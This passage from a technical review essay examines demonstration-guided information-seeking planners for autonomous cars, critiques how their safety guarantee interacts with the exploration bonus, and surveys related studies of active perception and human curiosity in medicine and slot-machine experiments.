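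Where probing was safe, the guided and unguided planners both reached their goals sooner than a planner with no information bonus, and fewer than 2% of runs had a near-miss. Where probing was dangerous, the unguided planner was still quick but had many near-misses. At the intersection, its near-miss rate exceeded the daily traffic rate of 0.35. The guided planner had significantly fewer near-misses in all three dangerous scenarios. It held back and let the other car go first, so it took longer to learn which type of driver it had met. A simple rule that made the robot probe for the first two steps and then react also caused many near-misses. No run ended in a collision.

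The improvement may not have come from knowing where to probe. Chen and colleagues tuned the bonus size for the unguided planner and used the same size for the guided one, whose multiplier always reduces the bonus. That gave the unguided planner an advantage in overall performance, but a smaller bonus alone might have prevented some near-misses. The guided planner kept its speed advantage in the safe scenarios, which suggests that the expert's example helped it choose where to probe. Running the unguided planner with several smaller bonuses would have shown how much the example helped.

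The test also favours probing, because the simulated drivers came from the same learned model that the planner used to predict them. Each driver was equally likely to be aggressive or conservative.

### A guarantee that cancels the caution

Chen and colleagues prove that the guided planner keeps the guarantee of POMDP-lite, which limits how often a robot can fall far short of the ideal planner. However, the proof requires $\lambda$ to grow in inverse proportion to the smallest multiplier for any move in any situation. A move the expert never made has a multiplier of 0.05/5.05, or 1/101, so $\lambda$ must be 101 times as large as before.

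The increase exactly cancels the reduction for undemonstrated moves, so they again earn the full bonus of the unguided planner. A move the expert made five times earns about 51 times that bonus. The robot would still prefer familiar ways of probing to unfamiliar ones, but it would put more weight on probing overall. The proof also relies on the guided bonus being strictly smaller than the unguided one, which is true only if $\lambda$ stays the same.

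This conflict is hard to avoid. A guarantee of near-ideal performance requires the robot to try anything that might turn out well, while the expert's example is meant to stop it from trying some of those things on people. In the simulations, Chen and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trial and did not raise it for the guided planner, so that planner had fewer near-misses but lacked the guarantee.

### How much people want to know, and when they may find out

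Li and colleagues' inquiry weight measures how much comfort, speed or safety a driver seems willing to give up for information. Chen and colleagues' multiplier is closer to a permission, based on whether a careful driver would make a certain move in a certain situation. The designer still decides how much weight the robot should give to learning.

A permission is much easier to learn from behaviour than the exchange rate. Estimating the exchange rate requires assuming what drivers believed beforehand and ruling out other motives, and behaviour alone often can't settle these questions. Chen and colleagues only had to count moves to learn the multiplier, but the counts don't show why the expert made each move. If the expert accelerated towards an intersection because the other car was clearly stopping, the robot still learns that accelerating there is an acceptable way to probe.

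Their data also leave out the opinion of the person being probed. The expert drove the probing car and might consider a move careful even if it felt like bullying to the driver in the next lane. Chen and colleagues could have asked the participants, who disliked close lane switches, to rate how safe each move felt, and then used those ratings in the multiplier.

Both methods multiply information by a factor that depends on the situation. Li and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, using gaps and speeds, and it reduced the error in mandatory lane changes but not in discretionary ones. A table of counts like Chen and colleagues' could replace the handwritten factor, although 40 lane changes would leave most of the table empty.

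Neither result is ready for use in a robot car. A car that adopted the average inquiry weight would seek almost no information about others beyond what its task required. The individual weights can't help it predict a stranger's behavior either, because the lane change would be over before the car had recorded enough data to fit them. A multiplier based on one careful experimenter is more usable, but different experts would presumably permit different moves.

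### Outside driving

Chen and colleagues suggest that their method could help a robot work out which recipe someone is following in a kitchen, or fetch parts for a person assembling furniture, but they did not test either application. In these settings, the main risk of probing would be wasted effort rather than a crash. Ghose and colleagues did test probing in a kitchen, but they designed the robot's objective themselves instead of learning it from demonstrations.

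Some robots learn from people where to look. *ActiveUMI* (2025) records people's head movements as they demonstrate a task wearing a virtual-reality headset, without using a robot, and then trains a robot to move its camera the same way. The robot learns to see around obstacles, but it copies the movements without estimating how useful a better view would be. *Act, Sense, Act* (2026) similarly argues that most earlier imitation methods don't treat sensing as a strategic way to resolve uncertainty.

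Good demonstrations of searching are also hard to get. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) describes them as cumbersome and unnatural to produce. For example, someone who can already see the object has to act out a search for it. The robot therefore starts with imperfect demonstrations and improves on them by trial and error, using a reward. In all this work, the robot learns about objects, not about what a person intends.

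Medicine offers better data for learning what information is worth. *Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) infers a decision-maker's priorities from which tests they order and when they stop. Its model has weights for getting the answer wrong, running out of time and the cost of each test. Suppose a doctor orders a conclusive test whenever the chance of one disease exceeds 1%, but orders the same test for another disease only when the chance exceeds 10%. The doctor is behaving as though missing the first disease were ten times as bad as missing the second.

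Doctors' beliefs are easier to model than drivers' beliefs. If the medical records contain the results of each test, and researchers know how common the diseases are and how accurate the tests are, they can calculate what the doctor should have believed at every step. Jarrett and van der Schaar use this calculated belief only as a compact description of doctors' behaviour, without assuming that doctors really calculate this way. Their model gives no reward for information itself, so a doctor in the model orders tests only to make a better decision.

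Laboratory experiments can control people's beliefs even more tightly. Solopchuk and Dayan (2025), in *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice*, had 250 people choose between two simulated slot machines. Participants first saw four payouts, sometimes three from one machine and one from the other. They then made either one choice or six. The researchers fitted an information bonus $\alpha$ to these choices:

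$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[\mu_A-\mu_B+\alpha I_A]/T\big)}$$

$\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average payouts seen so far, and $T$ sets how random the choices are. $I_A$ is 1 if the person has seen fewer payouts from machine $A$ than from machine $B$, −1 if they have seen more, and 0 if they have seen the same number from both. A bonus of 5 means that the person treats the less familiar machine as though its average payout were 5 points higher.

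The bonus was clearly larger when six choices remained than when one did. With one choice left, the person can't use anything they learn, so the increase shows that people seek information partly because it will be useful later. Li and colleagues have no comparable condition in which seeking information would be useless to the driver.

The participants were also largely unaware that they were seeking information. When Solopchuk and Dayan asked 100 of them to describe their strategies, only six mentioned anything related to it. A question about inquiry in the driving questionnaire might therefore have missed drivers who were probing.

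Researchers have also measured people's desire for information twice, which can help show whether it is a stable trait. In one experiment in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, people said whether they wanted to know facts about finance, such as the unemployment rate in Europe. The researchers fitted three weights to each person's answers, for how useful the information would be, how it would make them feel and how much it would add to their understanding. About three weeks later, 82 of the participants gave usable answers in a second round. Repeating the driving study this way would require recordings of the same drivers in several lane changes.

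None of these experiments measures how much people want to learn about one another. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, a review of research on people who play the same game together many times, argues that players often accept costs and risks to reduce their uncertainty about others, and that understanding other people has value in itself. The slot-machine experiment could test the second claim if two human partners replaced the machines. If participants still paid to learn about a partner just before their last choice, when the knowledge could no longer help them, its usefulness would not explain why they paid.
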